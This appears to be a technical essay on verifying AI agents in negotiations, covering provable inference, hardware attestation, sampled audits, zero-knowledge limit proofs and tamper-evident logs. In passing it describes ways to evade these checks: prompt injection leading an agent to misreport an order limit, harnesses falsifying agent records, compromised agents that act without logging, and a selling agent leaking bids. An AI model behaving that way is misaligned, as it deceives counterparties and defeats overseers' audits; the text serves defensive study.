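A supplier that commits to a secret pricing formula can prove that each price follows from it, because a formula is short and exact. Many agents instead follow instructions written for a language model. A selling agent's owner can commit to those instructions and to the model meant to follow them, but the buying agent still can't tell whether that model, with those instructions, wrote the messages it gets, because the owner could commit to one program and run another.

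The right program can also mislead if its data are wrong. If the owner enters 500 units of stock when the warehouse holds 300, an agent that follows its instructions exactly will still make a false report. A buyer therefore needs evidence about both the program and the data.

### What the owner has to fix

A model's weights determine how likely each next token is after a given text. To pin down what an agent does, its owner also has to fix:

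- the *number format*, because storing the weights with fewer digits saves money but changes some replies
- the *system prompt*, which contains the standing instructions that come before the conversation
- the *context*, which is everything else the model reads, such as earlier messages, stored memories and the results of tools
- the *sampling*, meaning the rule and the random numbers that pick each token
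- the *tools and surrounding code*, which assemble the prompt, carry out the model's requests and send the replies.

*VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower precision, pruned weights and altered prompts among common practices that can change a model's output without the user knowing. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) designed a commitment that covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and details such as when the model stops writing.

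An owner who committed only to the model's weights could still control almost everything the agent does. Suppose two selling agents use identical weights. One is instructed to "accept any offer above 640", and the other to "refuse the first three offers, whatever they are". Both could prove that their replies came from the committed weights. An owner could also insert a false memory into the context, or write code that discards the model's reply and sends a different one.

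A seller that has committed to a model, prompt and context can still rerun the model until it gets the answer it wants, unless the random numbers are also fixed. If the model would accept an offer of 700 in 95% of runs, the seller needs 20 attempts on average to get a refusal, and can then truthfully prove that the refusal came from what it committed to. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. In Song's scheme the provider contributes a value of its own, and Song says that the scheme doesn't stop a provider from trying many values. The two sides could avoid the problem with a coin toss like Blum's, in which the seller commits to its value before the buyer sends one.

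Even a complete commitment shows only that the program stayed the same. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof ties a reply to the committed private weights, not to the model size or computing effort the provider advertises.

### Proving the model's calculation

The proofs that work for a hidden price can in principle cover a language model, since its calculations also break down into simple steps. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim, which is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. These are proofs of *inference*, which means running a trained model to get a response.

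1. The provider rewrites the model to use only whole numbers and publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The client sends a prompt and a random value for the sampling.
3. The provider runs the model and sends the reply.
4. The provider proves that the committed weights, the prompt and the random value give exactly this reply.
5. The client checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

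The first step is necessary because a proof needs a calculation with one right answer, and ordinary models don't always give one. They use *floating-point* numbers, which the computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. If the computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

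Whole numbers also cause a problem, because proof systems calculate with remainders. Modulo 23, for example, 5 × 5 leaves 2, so a check of the remainders alone would accept 2 as the product of 5 and 5. Solberg's system works modulo a prime of about 2 billion, and a single sum inside a language model can reach a quarter of that. Each step therefore has a limit on the size of its numbers, and Solberg proves that the remainders and the true values always agree within these limits.

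In 2024 the best-known system of this kind, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger jobs.

| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per inference | about 200 KB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | no |
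| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | about 111 tokens per second, in batches | about 18.8 MB | yes |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic has released its FlashProve system as open source. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard eight-GPU deployment takes to read the same text. Solberg reports that proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through Sable's own engine. The ranges have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

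The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token the model rates most likely to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shorter reply still passes. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the point where the model stopped, and the sampling. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

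When an agent negotiates a sale, "We accept" and "We can't accept" may differ by a single token near the start of a long message. A proof about only the final token would not cover that difference, but a proof of the whole message would. If the system prompt contains the seller's minimum price, the proof must hide the prompt as well as the weights.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to provide this without changing how the provider runs its model. The provider commits to the intermediate results of the calculation, then proves that a random sample of them is correct, within the rounding error that honest hardware would produce. If half of the calculation were wrong, each sample would have an even chance of missing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it would be 1 in 2^105. Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools, enough to defeat a provider that makes 2^64 attempts. In a test with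 weaker settings, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time and 8 MiB.

With the default settings, though, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that secretly switch to a cheaper model, which makes nearly the whole calculation wrong. A seller could cheat in a negotiation by changing only the word "accept" or one digit of a price. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073, and the check would still miss a single changed token.

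A client who receives a proof of inference has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof, but not the provider or a chip maker. FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The seller could send its reply at once and the proof a few minutes later, which would be fast enough for a supply contract that takes days to negotiate but too slow for agents bidding for the next minute of computing time. The owner must also run the whole-number version of its model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' most likely next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge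 and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An owner should therefore test the version it has committed to rather than assume that it will negotiate as the original did.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an area designed to prevent the rest of the computer from reading or changing what is inside. The processor can then produce an *attestation*, which is evidence of which program is running there.

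1. The processor loads the program into the protected area and hashes it. This hash is called the *measurement*.
2. The buyer sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to its maker.
4. The buyer checks the signature, the random number and whether the measurement belongs to a program it accepts.

The random number shows that the attestation is new. The program can also have its messages or public key included in the signed data, so the buyer knows that the replies come from the attested program and not from another one on the same server.

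This approach takes far less computation than proving inference, because the program runs directly on the processor and the signature takes almost no time. It can also cover the surrounding code, the system prompt and the sampling, if the measurement includes them. If the owner could load a different prompt after the measurement, the attestation would show which program was running but not how it would bargain.

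The buyer also has to know what the measurement means. If the seller's code is public, the buyer can inspect it, hash it and compare the hash with the measurement, but a measurement of secret code doesn't tell the buyer what the code does. Allen and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, could show that some secret code has a useful property, but not that the agent the buyer is dealing with is running that code.

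Allen and colleagues describe a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A language model running in a trusted execution environment reads the secret code and writes an audit that includes the code's hash. The selling agent then presents an attestation with the same hash, so the buyer can tell that the audited program is running without seeing its code. But the audit's value depends on the model that writes it, and a seller could write code designed to fool that model. Allen and colleagues list the reliability of such audits as an open question.

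Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the maker of the chip. Song says this includes trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to *side channels*, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The method also works only on chips with the right features, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium processors.

Physical access is another risk. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that extract protected secrets by opening a server and attaching equipment to it, for instance between the processor and its memory. Chip makers have generally replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes NVIDIA's description of its H100 processor, which lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

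That exclusion is a problem for agents that bargain with each other, because attestation is supposed to protect the buyer from the seller's owner. An owner that keeps the server in its own building has the physical access needed to attack it. If the owner extracts the signing key, it can attest to any program, and the buyer's checks will still pass. The buyer is better protected if the seller's agent runs in the data centre of a cloud company with no interest in the sale, but the buyer then has to trust that company's physical security and staff as well as the chip maker.

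### Running a sample again

The most familiar check is to repeat the work and compare the results.

1. For each reply, the owner stores the context, the random numbers and the reply itself, and sends the other side a hash of this record.
2. An auditor later picks some of the records at random.
3. The auditor runs the committed program with the stored context and random numbers.
4. If the new reply doesn't match the old one, the auditor reports it.

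Re-running 1% of the replies adds roughly 1% to the computing bill. If the owner altered 1% of its replies, a random sample of 100 would include at least one altered reply 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. Random checks can therefore catch frequent alterations, but they are likely to miss a single change to an important reply. If the owner alters one reply in 10,000 and the auditor checks 1% of all replies, the change has a 99% chance of going undetected. The two sides could agree that the auditor always checks the message that closes or rejects a deal.

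The auditor needs the weights, the full context and the random numbers. Song notes that the client of a closed model never has these. The buyer can't be the auditor, because it would see the seller's minimum price in the context. So the two sides need a neutral third party that both trust to be honest and discreet, the role Goethe wanted Böttiger to play.

Rounding is a problem here too, because it can make an honest reply differ from the auditor's result when the auditor runs the model on a different processor. Allen and colleagues describe two remedies. Verde forces every computer to add numbers in the same order, while TAO lets each machine work normally and accepts small differences within limits measured in advance for each operation. TAO is easier to use on existing hardware, but it also accepts errors that stay within those limits.

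If the owner and the auditor disagree, a judge can find out who is right without repeating the whole calculation. Each side commits to the state of the computer after every step. The judge asks both for the state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. By repeatedly halving the range, the judge can narrow a trillion steps down to one in about 40 rounds. The judge then runs that one step. Allen and colleagues explain that blockchain systems already use this method for simple programs. The method is harder to apply to language models because of rounding and because updating a commitment to a large memory is slow.

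Another method has the client sample parts of the provider's calculation instead of its replies. The provider commits to every intermediate value. The client picks one of the final values at random and follows a path back through the model's layers. At each layer, the provider opens the values and weights on the path, and the client checks that they are consistent. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a version of this method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

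| | Time to commit or prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| Sampled calculation | 5.8 milliseconds | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 milliseconds |

The method is much more efficient but gives a weaker guarantee. It can expose a provider that ran a different model, because models that behave differently also have different internal values. But according to Allen and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that it stops a provider that invents a whole set of internal values designed to pass the check. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights.

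### Checking a smaller program

In many deals the buyer doesn't need to verify a language model. If a separate program holds the seller's minimum of 640 and decides on each offer, the buyer only needs to check that program. The program only compares two numbers, so a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly can take milliseconds, and a person can read its code in a minute.

The drawback of this design is that a fixed rule can't take account of a buyer that offers 630 with faster payment, unless somebody thought of that case in advance. An owner could leave more of the judgement to the model, but the other side would then have to check more of the model.

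### A limit that hides the amount

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system built around such simple checks. A *predicate* is a statement about data that is either true or false, such as "this order is at most $10 million". In the main example, one agent prepares a $7.35 million order for a client, and a second agent must confirm that the order is within the client's limit. Today the first agent would usually send the amount or just say that the order is within the limit.

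Sending the amount reveals more than the second agent needs, which European data protection law requires companies to avoid. Accepting the agent's word is risky even if its owner is honest, because someone could hide instructions in a document that the agent reads (*prompt injection*) and cause it to say that a forbidden order is allowed. The hidden instructions can't help the agent produce a valid proof of a false statement.

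The system works in five steps.

1. The agent asks to place an order. A gateway, which is a small program with no language model in it, issues a one-time number for that order, the two agents and the current version of the rule.
2. A separate program next to the client's data reads the amount and commits to it.
3. That program proves that the committed amount is within the limit. The proof includes the one-time number.
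4. The gateway checks the proof and records the result.
5. The second agent learns that the order is allowed, but not its size.

To show that the amount is at most $10 million, the program proves that both the amount and the limit minus the amount lie between 0 and about 4.3 billion cents. An order of $12.5 million would make the difference negative. In arithmetic with remainders, that negative number becomes a positive one with more than 70 digits, so it fails the range check. The gateway computes the commitment to the difference itself, from the limit and the commitment to the amount. This uses the same property of Pedersen commitments that let one bidder outbid another by a cent without knowing the bid.

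On one rented processor core, proving took 6.2 milliseconds and checking took 1.0 milliseconds, with a proof of 608 bytes. The detailed results give these figures for a single range, but the limit needs two, so a complete check may take somewhat longer. Both steps are still fast enough to run each time an agent uses a tool. The system can also combine proofs. Combining sixteen larger proofs reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928, though the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds to make.

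Agents need a standard place to put such a proof in their messages. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and *Agent2Agent* is one for messages between agents. Neither has a field for proofs, so Gopalakrishna proposed one and made it work with both. Orders without a required proof are rejected.

Gopalakrishna ran eleven experiments that included these attempts to cheat:

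- changing one bit of a valid proof
- reusing a proof with a new one-time number or a new version of the rule
- registering a looser rule without the signature of the team that sets the rules
- editing an old entry in the record
- building a proof around a "bit" with the value 2, with 2,000 random variations.

The system rejected or detected all of the forgery attempts. It also passed 19 checks of its behaviour over the two standards, including one in which an agent presented a valid proof for the wrong order. Gopalakrishna describes the forgery attempts as a test of the software, since the security depends on the underlying mathematics.

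The signature on the rules prevents agents from defining their own predicates. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register a limit of $20 million and then produce a valid proof that it had stayed within that limit.

### From the database to the commitment

The proof shows only that the *committed* amount is within the $10 million limit. If the real order is for $12.5 million but a program commits to a false amount of $7.35 million, the proof will be valid even though the order is too large.

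Gopalakrishna calls this the problem of *source integrity* and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the resources needed to produce proofs. One solution is to have the database, or a program running beside it, make and sign the commitment. The agent then never handles the amount, so it can't substitute another. The company that runs the database must install the program and make sure it commits to the correct amounts.

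A second answer ties the proof to an attestation, so that the gateway can check which program read the amount.

1. The gateway issues a one-time number.
2. A program in a trusted execution environment reads the amount from the database and commits to it.
3. The program requests an attestation. The signed data include a hash of the commitment, the rule, the one-time number and the order.
4. The program makes its proof and includes a hash of the attestation in the calculation of the proof's challenge.
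5. The gateway checks the attestation, compares the measurement with the one that the rule-setting team has approved, and then checks the proof.

The two documents now refer to each other. Without the hash in step 3, a cheat could attach a genuine attestation to a commitment made by a different program, and without the hash in step 4, it could move a valid proof to another attestation. The shared one-time number keeps it from pairing a new document with an old one.

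Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation authority, software that stands in for the chip maker. Anyone can work out the mock's secret key, so the tests are not evidence of security against a real attacker. They do show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects documents that don't match. Real attestations would make the messages several kilobytes long instead of 608 bytes, and the rule-setting team would have to approve a new measurement each time someone updated the program.

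A real trusted execution environment would also need a safe connection to the database. In Amazon's version, for instance, the protected program has no network connection and gets everything through the surrounding computer. If the seller owns that computer, the seller could use it to pass along a false order. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from inside the protected area to the database, with the database's identity built into the measured program. The surrounding computer could then block the data but not change them. Gopalakrishna has specified this connection but not yet built and measured it.

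Even a complete chain of evidence can show only what the database contains, not whether it is correct. If a clerk typed 500 when the shelves held 300, the selling agent can still prove that the database contains 500. The buyer then has to rely on the reputation of whoever keeps the database, or have someone count the stock. Allen and colleagues make the same point about *oracles*, the services that feed outside data to blockchain programs. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

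Another reason a database that the seller controls is weak evidence is that the seller could change the entry to 500 just before the protected program reads it and change it back afterwards. Attestation is more useful when the source belongs to someone with no stake in the deal, such as a bank confirming a balance or an independent warehouse confirming what it stores.

### Permission for one request, execution of another

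*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) looks at the moment after a proof has passed. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández want an agent to prove that it has permission for a particular request, not just that it is a known agent with general authority. Their model ties each proof to the agent's identity, the request, the circumstances and the policy. Leaving out any of these would let someone reuse a proof where it doesn't belong. If the proof didn't name the agent, for example, a second agent could copy it.

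In their prototype, the agent publishes a hash of its plan and proves that it knows the secret behind its public identity, that it knows a plan with that hash, and that the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy. A gateway rejects any proof whose one-time number it has seen before. Each proof was 805 bytes and took about 352 milliseconds to make and about 309 to check. These times include starting the software for each run, so they are not comparable with Gopalakrishna's.

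Suppose a purchasing agent gets permission to pay 12,000 euros to supplier 417, then sends the money to supplier 902. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the request the agent described and doesn't control what the agent does next. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this as a basic limit of such proofs, not a fault in their prototype. Circumstances can also change. A payment that was within budget at noon may exceed it by one o'clock if another agent has spent the money.

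They acknowledge that their prototype doesn't yet check the circumstances of a request, although their model includes them, and that it can handle only fixed policies written into the proof system in advance. Nobody has independently audited the code. The proof system needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could also break the proof system. They haven't tested chains of agents, in which one agent passes part of its task to another. Each agent in such a chain would have to prove that its permission is no broader than the previous agent's.

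The gap between permission and execution closes if the system that checks the proof also carries out the request. In Gabbay's example of a payment certificate, the bank could take the supplier and the amount directly from the certificate and ignore anything else the agent sends. Gopalakrishna's design similarly requires the gateway to be the only route to the protected action, because an agent that could also place orders by email could bypass the proof check.

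This works for payments and orders because a computer performs them. A gateway can't perform physical actions, such as loading 500 units onto a truck. For those, the other side can get at most a later statement from someone who was there, such as a carrier's signed receipt, and a record that neither side can secretly change.

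## Logs that fix what was said and when

Suppose a supplier's agent tells three buyers that it will use the same sealed pricing formula for all of them. It could send each buyer a commitment to a different formula, and every later proof would pass, because each buyer checks only its own commitment. Two parties can establish the order of events between them by signing messages that quote earlier ones, as in Blum's protocol, but buyers who never talk to each other can't compare what they received. They need a shared record that shows everyone the same entries in the same order and remains available if a party later denies what it said.

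People can add entries to an *append-only log*, but nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed. The supplier would sign its commitment and add it to the log, and the buyers would wait to see it there before sending offers. All three buyers would then hold the supplier to the same commitment, which provably came before their offers. The supplier couldn't deny making it without claiming that someone had stolen its signing key.

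### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest log of this kind is a *hash chain*. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash, so hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ). If the log's operator changes entry 3, h₃ and every later hash change, so a buyer that saved h₈ would notice.

Without a saved hash, the buyer has nothing to compare the log against. The operator can change an entry and quickly recompute the whole chain, and the new chain will verify. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, points out that the shortened chain still verifies because every remaining link is intact.

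Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to the chain ending in h₈, a buyer needs h₂, entry 3 and all the entries after it. In a log of a million entries, the buyer might have to hash nearly all of them.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the *root*, remains. In the table, H₃₋₄ is the hash that covers entries 3 and 4.

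| Level | Hashes in a log of eight entries |
|---|---|
| Root | H₁₋₈ |
| Groups of four | H₁₋₄, H₅₋₈ |
| Pairs | H₁₋₂, H₃₋₄, H₅₋₆, H₇₋₈ |
| Single entries | H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄, H₅, H₆, H₇, H₈ |

The operator signs and publishes the root. If the supplier's commitment is entry 3, the hashes H₄, H₁₋₂ and H₅₋₈ are enough to prove that it is in the log.

1. The buyer hashes the commitment to get H₃.
2. It hashes H₃ together with H₄ to get H₃₋₄.
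3. It hashes H₁₋₂ together with H₃₋₄ to get H₁₋₄.
4. It hashes H₁₋₄ together with H₅₋₈ and checks that the result is the signed root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. To fake one, the operator would have to find a collision in the hash function. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^20 (about a million) entries needs a proof of twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

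An inclusion proof shows that a commitment is in the log, but it can't show that no other commitment is there. The supplier might have logged a second commitment for the same negotiation and shown that one to another buyer. Someone has to read every entry to rule this out.

### Proving that the log only grew

Suppose the buyer saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₆. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator sends the buyer H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. The buyer computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If they match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries haven't changed. Such a *consistency proof* takes at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries, according to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

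An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, which is called a *split view*. It could show one buyer a tree in which entry 3 seals a cheap formula and another buyer a tree in which entry 3 seals an expensive one, and keep extending both. Each buyer would receive valid proofs, so the buyers can discover the split only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated.

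Laurie and colleagues wrote their specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to an earlier IETF draft, Merkle trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs", because comparing roots would expose a split view. But in the final text, Laurie and colleagues tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party, since ways for users to compare roots were still a research topic.

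Independent *witnesses* can make the comparison for everyone. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and buyers accept only roots that four of them have signed. Two conflicting trees would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Unlike Böttiger, the witnesses handle only hashes, so they have no price to leak.

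### What happened with website certificates

Certificate Transparency has the best-tested logs of this type. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Browsers use a certificate to check which cryptographic key belongs to a website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and one issued to the wrong person can help them impersonate the site.

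Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to including the certificate within a fixed period, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. If the operator doesn't include the certificate in time, the timestamp is evidence of the failure. A log operator and an authority could still collude to hide a certificate for a while, so Laurie and colleagues recommend timestamps from several logs.

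Website owners have to detect bad certificates themselves, because the logs don't detect them or stop an authority from issuing them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them in the days before its September report, through its vulnerability-reporting programme and a Certificate Transparency mailing list. It had no evidence that anyone had misused them.

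A certificate authority issued several rogue TLS certificates for Cloudflare's DNS service, and Cloudflare didn't notice them even though it runs Certificate Transparency logs itself. "We failed three times," the company admitted, as quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alerts had missed certificates for numerical addresses, and it hadn't filtered out enough routine alerts. The public record let outsiders find the certificates, but by then some had been usable for more than a year.

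Agents could watch a log with less effort than people can. A buyer's agent could read each new entry and raise an alarm if the supplier logged a second commitment for the same negotiation. But someone has to tell the agent what to look for, and Cloudflare's alerts failed at that step.

### Logs and receipts for agents

Several proposals from 2026 adapt these logs to agents. Many build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF architecture in which someone registers a signed statement with a log and gets a receipt. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines receipts for an agent's individual actions. The June version, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), notes that the Agent2Agent standard "does not address non-repudiation", so the standard alone doesn't stop an agent from later denying that it sent a message.

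In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds attestation as evidence of where a record came from. The log then makes the record's existence "later un-deniable".

These are drafts by individuals, not adopted standards. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined the request for a founding session in July. In November Shaw said it was not yet a working group. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September and that a European one was awaiting approval. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically,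 starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

Software for this is already available, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has an audit log protected by linked hashes. But *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept no comparable record, and the other three kept only a log written by that same software.

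### What never reached the log

Dai and colleagues also tested what a hash chain proves about an agent's record. They made a coding agent's *harness*, the program that connects the model to its tools and writes the record, falsify 28 records as it ran. The harness left out a reply from the model in half of them and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other half. All 28 passed the hash chain's check, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

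Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of the coding agent SWE-agent left some of the model's tool requests out of its records. For instance, when the model sent several requests at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection.

Zhao proves that better signatures can't solve this problem. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The claim may be true, or the agent may also have sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log, including its signatures and hashes, would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log can't conclude that the claim is true. One email can disprove the claim if the mail server recorded it and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it.

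*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026) offers auditors both integrity and completeness, but according to Zhao's argument, completeness can apply only to actions that pass through Mandato's checks.

A second log, kept independently, can expose omissions in the first. Dai and colleagues logged, from outside the harness, its traffic with the model and the processes it started, then compared this log with the harness's own record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An operator who controlled the outside log could still rewrite it, but the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the log byte for byte. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method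 works on long negotiations.

In a negotiation, each agent can keep a second record of what the other says. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the party that receives an agent's action signs the receipt. If a buying agent logs every message it gets, the seller can't erase an awkward promise by leaving it out of its own log. This doesn't help with messages that both sides want to hide. For example, if a selling agent secretly tells one bidder what another has offered, both the seller and that bidder have a reason to leave the message out of their logs.

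Entries can also go missing when someone searches the log. *Notarized Agents* warns that an operator could return only some of the matching receipts, each with a valid proof. Sending receipts to several independent logs and searching all of them makes it harder to hide a receipt, because every log's operator would have to omit it.

### Refusing what isn't logged

Another remedy is to make unlogged actions useless. Two agents could agree that an acceptance counts only if it comes with a log receipt, just as browsers can reject a certificate without a timestamp. The seller then gains nothing by accepting an offer without logging the acceptance, because the buyer will ignore it.

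Shaw measured a version of this for agents that need permission to use a tool. The service that grants permission writes its decision to a hash chain before it answers, and if it can't write, it refuses the request. Shaw ran it 70 times, usually with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain. In five further runs, Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

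The chain recorded some decisions that had no effect. In 4,548 cases the answer came after the two-second limit at which a client would normally give up, and in another 287 it never came. An entry therefore shows that the service made a decision but doesn't show whether the agent acted on it. The method also slowed requests. One customer's agents could make a median of 58.5 requests per second while keeping 99% of answers within half a second. Shaw built both the system and the test, and ran everything on one laptop.

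The guarantee holds only if the customer sets agents to refuse to act when they get no answer. By default, they go ahead and leave a note in a local file. Shaw also assumes that every action passes through the service. Gopalakrishna raises a similar concern about spreading proof checks across many agents, because a compromised one could "verify, act, and never log".

Requiring receipts works for payments, orders and acceptances, because another party has to carry them out or honour them. The requirement doesn't work for threats or false claims about stock, which can influence the other agent as soon as it reads them. The receiving program could discard unlogged messages before the model sees them, but only on channels the program controls.

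### What a log reveals

Public logs can expose more than their users intend. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs reveal website names that outsiders might not otherwise find, which can help an attacker choose a target. Looking up an entry also reveals to the log's operator who is interested in it. To avoid these lookups, they prefer websites to send the inclusion proof with the certificate. A supplier's agent could likewise send an inclusion proof with its commitment.

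Agents can log salted hashes instead of the messages themselves. *Mandato* does this for sensitive values, so a company can reveal one later without keeping all of them in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents and lets the owner disclose individual events. It also posts evidence of the log to a blockchain, a record copied across many computers, to make later changes to the log harder to hide.

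If log entries carry the traders' names, a competitor can see who deals with whom and how often, even when the rest of each entry is hashed or encrypted. The parties could restrict access to the log, but then fewer people could spot a second commitment or a split view.

The number of entries in a log can itself be useful evidence. In the earlier example, a supplier had five test reports on a component and sent a buyer only the three good ones. If an independent laboratory had logged a salted hash of every report under the component's serial number, the buyer would have seen five entries and could have asked for the other two reports. However, the supplier's competitors could also have counted the entries.

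## How verified disclosure changes incentives to mislead

A buyer who knows that a component has five test reports but receives only three can guess that the other two were bad. A supplier that expects this has less to gain by hiding bad reports. Tools for proving facts therefore affect what agents choose to reveal as well as which lies they can get away with, but the party that receives the information doesn't always benefit.

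*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

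### Talk, proof and a committed policy

Suppose first that the prosecutor knows who is guilty but can't prove it, so his claims are cheap talk. If the judge convicted whenever the prosecutor said "guilty", he would say it about everyone. She would then learn nothing from the word, an outcome called babbling. She would still think each defendant 30% likely to be guilty, so she acquits them all.

Now suppose the prosecutor can prove guilt whenever a defendant is guilty. (This assumes that proved facts match the world, which is a separate problem.) He proves the guilt of 30 out of 100 defendants. The judge knows that he would have proved the guilt of the other 70 if he could, so she acquits them.

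A prosecutor who already knows the facts can't win more convictions by being vague. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain that he will always send whichever permitted message works best. If 70 of 100 defendants are innocent and a vague statement ever led to a conviction, he would make it about all 70. At most 30 of the 100 people it described would then be guilty, so the judge would acquit them.

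Finally, suppose the prosecutor publicly chooses a test before he knows who is guilty, and binds himself to report every result. He picks a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, so the judge convicts all 60. No other test can produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 are guilty.

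| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only talk | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prove guilt | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Commit to a test and report the result | 60 | 30 | 70 |

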